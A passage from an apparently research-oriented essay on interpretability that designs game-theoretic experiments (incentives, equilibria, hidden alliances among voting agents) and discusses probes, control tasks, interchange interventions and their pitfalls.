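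The model will keep playing B if the copied part contains anything simpler, including the source's finished answer, an expectation that the opponent will play B, or a mistaken belief that B is dominant for the model itself. The researcher should also ask the model for its own payoffs after the copy, because those should not have changed.

### An equilibrium

In the third game, the row player gets $x$ points if both play A, 1 point if both play B, and nothing otherwise. The column player gets 1 point if the letters differ:

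| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | $x$, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No fixed pair of actions is an equilibrium, because the column player would rather switch when the letters match and the row player would rather switch when they differ. In equilibrium, both players therefore randomise, and a player is willing to do that only if both actions earn the same on average.

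Let the row player choose A with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$. The row player earns $xq$ from A and $1-q$ from B, so

$$xq = 1-q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+x}.$$

The column player earns $1-p$ from A and $p$ from B, so $p = 1/2$, whatever $x$ is. Raising $x$ from 1 to 4 lowers the column player's probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.2 and leaves the row player's at 0.5. The row player's reward for A has quadrupled, but the column player now chooses A so rarely that both of the row player's actions earn 0.8.

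This is a good test because the equilibrium response to the change is the opposite of the obvious one. A row player who is attracted by the larger number will choose A more often, although the equilibrium weight has not changed. A column player who looks only at their own payoffs will see no reason to change, although their strategy is the one that should. A column player who expects the row player to choose A for the payoff of 4 will always play B, which goes past the equilibrium value of 0.2. The model should state its probabilities in words instead of choosing an action.

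For a probe, the researcher should vary the payoff for BB too. If it is $y$, the column player's weight on A becomes $y/(x+y)$. The payoffs (4, 1) and (8, 2) both give 0.2, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give 0.5. A weighted sum $\alpha x + \beta y$ can't reproduce this. To give the same value for (4, 1) and (8, 2), it needs $4\alpha + \beta = 0$, and to give the same value for (1, 1) and (2, 2), it needs $\alpha + \beta = 0$. Both hold only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, and then the sum can't tell 0.2 from 0.5. A linear probe that gets these cases right must be using something that the network has computed. (Other transformations that preserve equilibria would serve the same purpose.)

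The interchange intervention can also show where the model computes the equilibrium. In one test, the model is the column player, (1, 1) is the base and (4, 4) is the source. The equilibrium weight on A is 0.5 in both games. If the researcher copies only the part of the source that holds the row player's payoff for AA, the base game effectively becomes (4, 1), and the model's stated weight should fall to 0.2. If she instead copies an equilibrium that the model has already computed, the weight should stay at 0.5. Repeating this at each layer would show roughly where the model's answer stops depending on the payoffs and starts depending on the computed equilibrium. When the model is the row player, neither copy should change its weight.

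The models that Nie and colleagues trained on solved games are the best candidates for this test.

### Who is allied with whom

Four agents submit proposals of equal quality, and each must vote for another agent's proposal. Each agent's private brief names a secret partner whose proposal it should support, and says that the other two agents are also partners. The briefs differ only in the partner's name. There are three possible pairings, and since every agent is hiding a partnership, suspicion scores for individual agents can't distinguish the pairings.

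Agent 1 could vote correctly just by storing a favourite name. A representation of the alliances should also affect what it expects of the others. The researcher can run agent 1 with agent 2 as its partner, copy in the pairing from a run where its partner is agent 3, and ask about everyone's votes:

| | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 votes for | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 1 expects agent 2 to vote for | 1 | 4 |
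| Agent 1 expects agent 4 to vote for | 3 | 2 |

If the copied part holds only a favourite name, the first row should change and the other two should not. To rule out that it holds a finished answer, experimenters can change the base prompt so that agent 1 has to reject a proposal instead of supporting one. Agent 1 will then reject agent 3's proposal if the copy carries over the answer "3", but spare it if the copy carries over the alliance. Agents who have the same brief but refuse to follow it are another useful control, because a change of partner shouldn't affect their votes.

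A probe for alliances has to take activations from two agents and predict a fact about the pair. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with small poker-playing networks in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*. They compressed each network's way of playing into a vector, called a policy embedding, then trained a linear predictor to estimate from two players' embeddings how much one would win against the other.

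Two methods learn embeddings from records of play. The one that better predicts payoffs between players reduced the squared error by 52% in Kuhn poker, compared with always guessing the average payoff, but by only 19% in the larger game of Leduc poker. The other method was better at recognising which of 500 players had produced a record (48% against 26% in Kuhn poker). An embedding can therefore identify a player well without containing much about how that player fares against others.

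In the game Liar's Dice, Wang and colleagues also used embeddings to choose a counter-strategy against each new opponent from a library of 450. These choices earned 0.351 on average, only slightly more than the 0.343 from always using the strategy with the best average record and well below the 0.538 from the best choice in hindsight. A probe that identifies an agent's opponent or partner could provide just as little information about what the agent should do.

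The linear predictor also has a limitation that matters for alliances. If it takes two vectors side by side, it can only add a score for one agent to a score for the other. Suppose that one pair is working on plan X and the other on plan Y, and that an agent's activations contain $+1$ for X and $-1$ for Y. Two agents are allied exactly when the product of their numbers is $+1$. Adding their numbers gives $+2$ for the pair on plan X, $-2$ for the pair on plan Y and 0 for two agents who aren't allied. The sum therefore ranks one allied pair first and the other last, for an AUROC of 0.5, and weighting the two agents differently doesn't help. The probe should instead use a score that multiplies the two agents' activations,

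$$s_{ij} = h_i^{\top} W h_j,$$

where the researcher fits the matrix $W$ to labelled pairs. She should then check whether both allied pairs rank above the other four. Looking only at the top pair isn't enough, because the simple sum gets that one right too.

But two agents can share a plan without being allied, so in some runs the researcher should give both pairs the same plan. A probe that only compares plans will then fail, while one that detects the partnership should still work.

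### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe that multiplies activations is flexible enough to memorise a lot of its training data. To measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented tasks with arbitrary answers. Their real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

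| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for word labels | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, for word labels | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multiplying two words' activations, for grammatical links | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |

The neural network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so it is a worse probe than the linear one despite seeming as good on the real task. The last row is the closest to the alliance probe, because it also predicts a relation between two items. Its low selectivity suggests that relational probes need this control more than ordinary linear probes do. Hewitt and Liang found that restricting the size of a probe's matrices usually improved selectivity with little loss of accuracy, and the same restriction would make sense for $W$.

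*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need such baselines but objects to the design of the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which may make it too unlike the real task for a fair comparison.

In games, the control's random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as the opponent's name or the wording of the prompt. If they were assigned to payoff tables and every table was new, even a very flexible probe would score at chance, because it couldn't apply memorised labels to unseen tables. For alliances, each pair of names could get a fixed random label.

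*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control that also suits games. Its probes predict whether copying a given activation from a chain of thought will succeed, and copying succeeds more often for early positions in the chain. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that relies only on position should do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for a repeated game would shuffle the labels among games with the same wording and round number.

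A study that uses control tasks still needs the other baselines, which are a predictor trained on the raw prompt and the same probe on an untrained network. The researcher should also test each probe, without retraining, on prompts with new names and wordings, and compare the effects of steering and erasure with those of random directions of the same strength.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

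Interchange interventions have problems of their own, because the researcher usually has to search for the part of the activations to copy. In the simplest case, she looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces the base's component along it with the source's:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can succeed even if the model never uses the variable. Suppose the activations have just two coordinates. One records the opponent's dominant action, but nothing later in the network reads it. The other would make the model play B, but it is zero in both prompts. The source is $(1, 0)$ and the base is $(-1, 0)$. If the search settles on $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives

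$$h' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The unused record of the opponent's action switches on a coordinate that neither prompt activates, and the model plays B as predicted. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They think copies are less prone to this problem in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and they describe a result there that further experiments confirmed.

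Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Their reply makes it harder to reject a swap just because part of its direction has no effect, but a successful swap is still not sufficient evidence.

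The controls in the incentives game would catch the direction in this example, because it pushes the model toward B regardless of payoffs and so would change the answer even when A is dominant for the model. The controls wouldn't catch a direction that produces a real expectation about the opponent if the model normally forms that expectation in some other way. Erasing the direction would help detect this case. If the model normally relies on the direction, erasing it should make the model worse at predicting opponents, and erasing a random direction should not.

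Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a broader version of the problem. They searched a small language model for a feature that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow it, yet the search found a swap that strongly affected the verb. The search had linked a direction that separates the subjects by gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb's number. This required only linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use.

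In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a similar feature for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the answers as predicted, but erasing its two dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They note that models can compensate for erased components, so the small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

Their nonsense rule suggests an easy control for games. The researcher can mention in each prompt whether the opponent is left-handed, then search for a feature that makes the model play A against left-handers and B against everyone else. If this search succeeds about as often as the search for the opponent's incentives, success with the incentives is very weak evidence that the model represents them.

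The other main objection is that the search can have too much freedom. The researcher can transform the activations, swap some of the transformed coordinates and transform the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be made to match any algorithm for it if the transformation can be any reversible function. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. These models can't identify the recipient, but flexible transformations still reached 100% interchange accuracy.

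The natural reply is to allow only linear transformations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. The 2025 experiments also give this reply some support. As a language model learned the task, the accuracy of linear transformations rose roughly in line with its ability. The most flexible transformations were nearly perfect throughout, but they failed when the test sentences used new names.

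For the four games, the researcher should therefore commit in advance to a linear transformation, fit it on some payoffs, names and wordings, and test it on others. She should also run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. *Parasite Features* shows that linearity isn't enough, so she still needs the left-handed opponents and the cases where nothing should change.

### What a null result would not show

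If none of these swaps changes the model's choice, the first thing to check is whether the model can solve the games at all. If it plays A in both versions of the incentives game, there is no correct switch for the swap to reproduce, so the failed swap adds no new evidence.

If the model solves the games but the swaps fail, it may hold the variable in more than one place. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which normally inactive backup components take over when a researcher disables the main ones. The researcher may also have looked too early, before the model had computed what the opponent believes. A small experiment can also miss a real effect. If none of 30 swaps works, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

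Failed probes are equally ambiguous. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited, and the property may still be present.

A null result would be more informative if the same search had succeeded on a model known to contain the representation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a way to build such a model, by training a network so that its internal structure matches a chosen algorithm. A researcher could train a network to find the opponent's dominant action and best-respond to it, then ask a colleague to locate the variable that encodes that action without being told where it is. If the colleague's search misses the variable, then a failed search on an ordinary language model would be only weak evidence that the representation is absent.

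### Who could run them

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can run the behavioural half of each design, and that half alone rules out many shortcuts. Probes and swaps require the model's activations, which the interfaces to closed models such as GPT-5 don't provide. Even among open models, Sobotka and colleagues tested only models below 100 billion parameters, and they compressed those above 30 billion to save memory and computation.

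For closed frontier models, only the companies that hold the weights and any outsiders they give access to can run the full experiments. Those outsiders would need to run their own interventions, because the result can depend on the layer, the transformation and the prompts. A company's summary of a successful swap would leave out much of what a reader needs to judge it.

The table summarises the predictions. For the first three games, the last column describes a swap between two prompts that call for the same answer:

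| Variable | What changes | Correct behaviour | A typical shortcut | Prediction for the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The opponent's dominant action, from A to B | Switch from A to B | Play A both times | B, though both prompts call for A |
| Second-order belief | The action that the opponent wrongly thinks is dominant for the model, from A to B | Switch from A to B if the opponent wants to match, and from B to A if it wants to mismatch | Treat the misprinted payoffs as one's own | A, though both prompts call for B |
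| Equilibrium | The row player's payoff for AA, from 1 to 4 | Row's weight on A stays at 0.5; column's falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | Play A more often as the row player | 0.2 for the column player, though both prompts call for 0.5 |
| Coalition | The pairing of four agents with identical roles | Vote for one's partner and expect the other two to vote for each other | Store a favourite name | Agent 1's vote and its expectations of the others all change |
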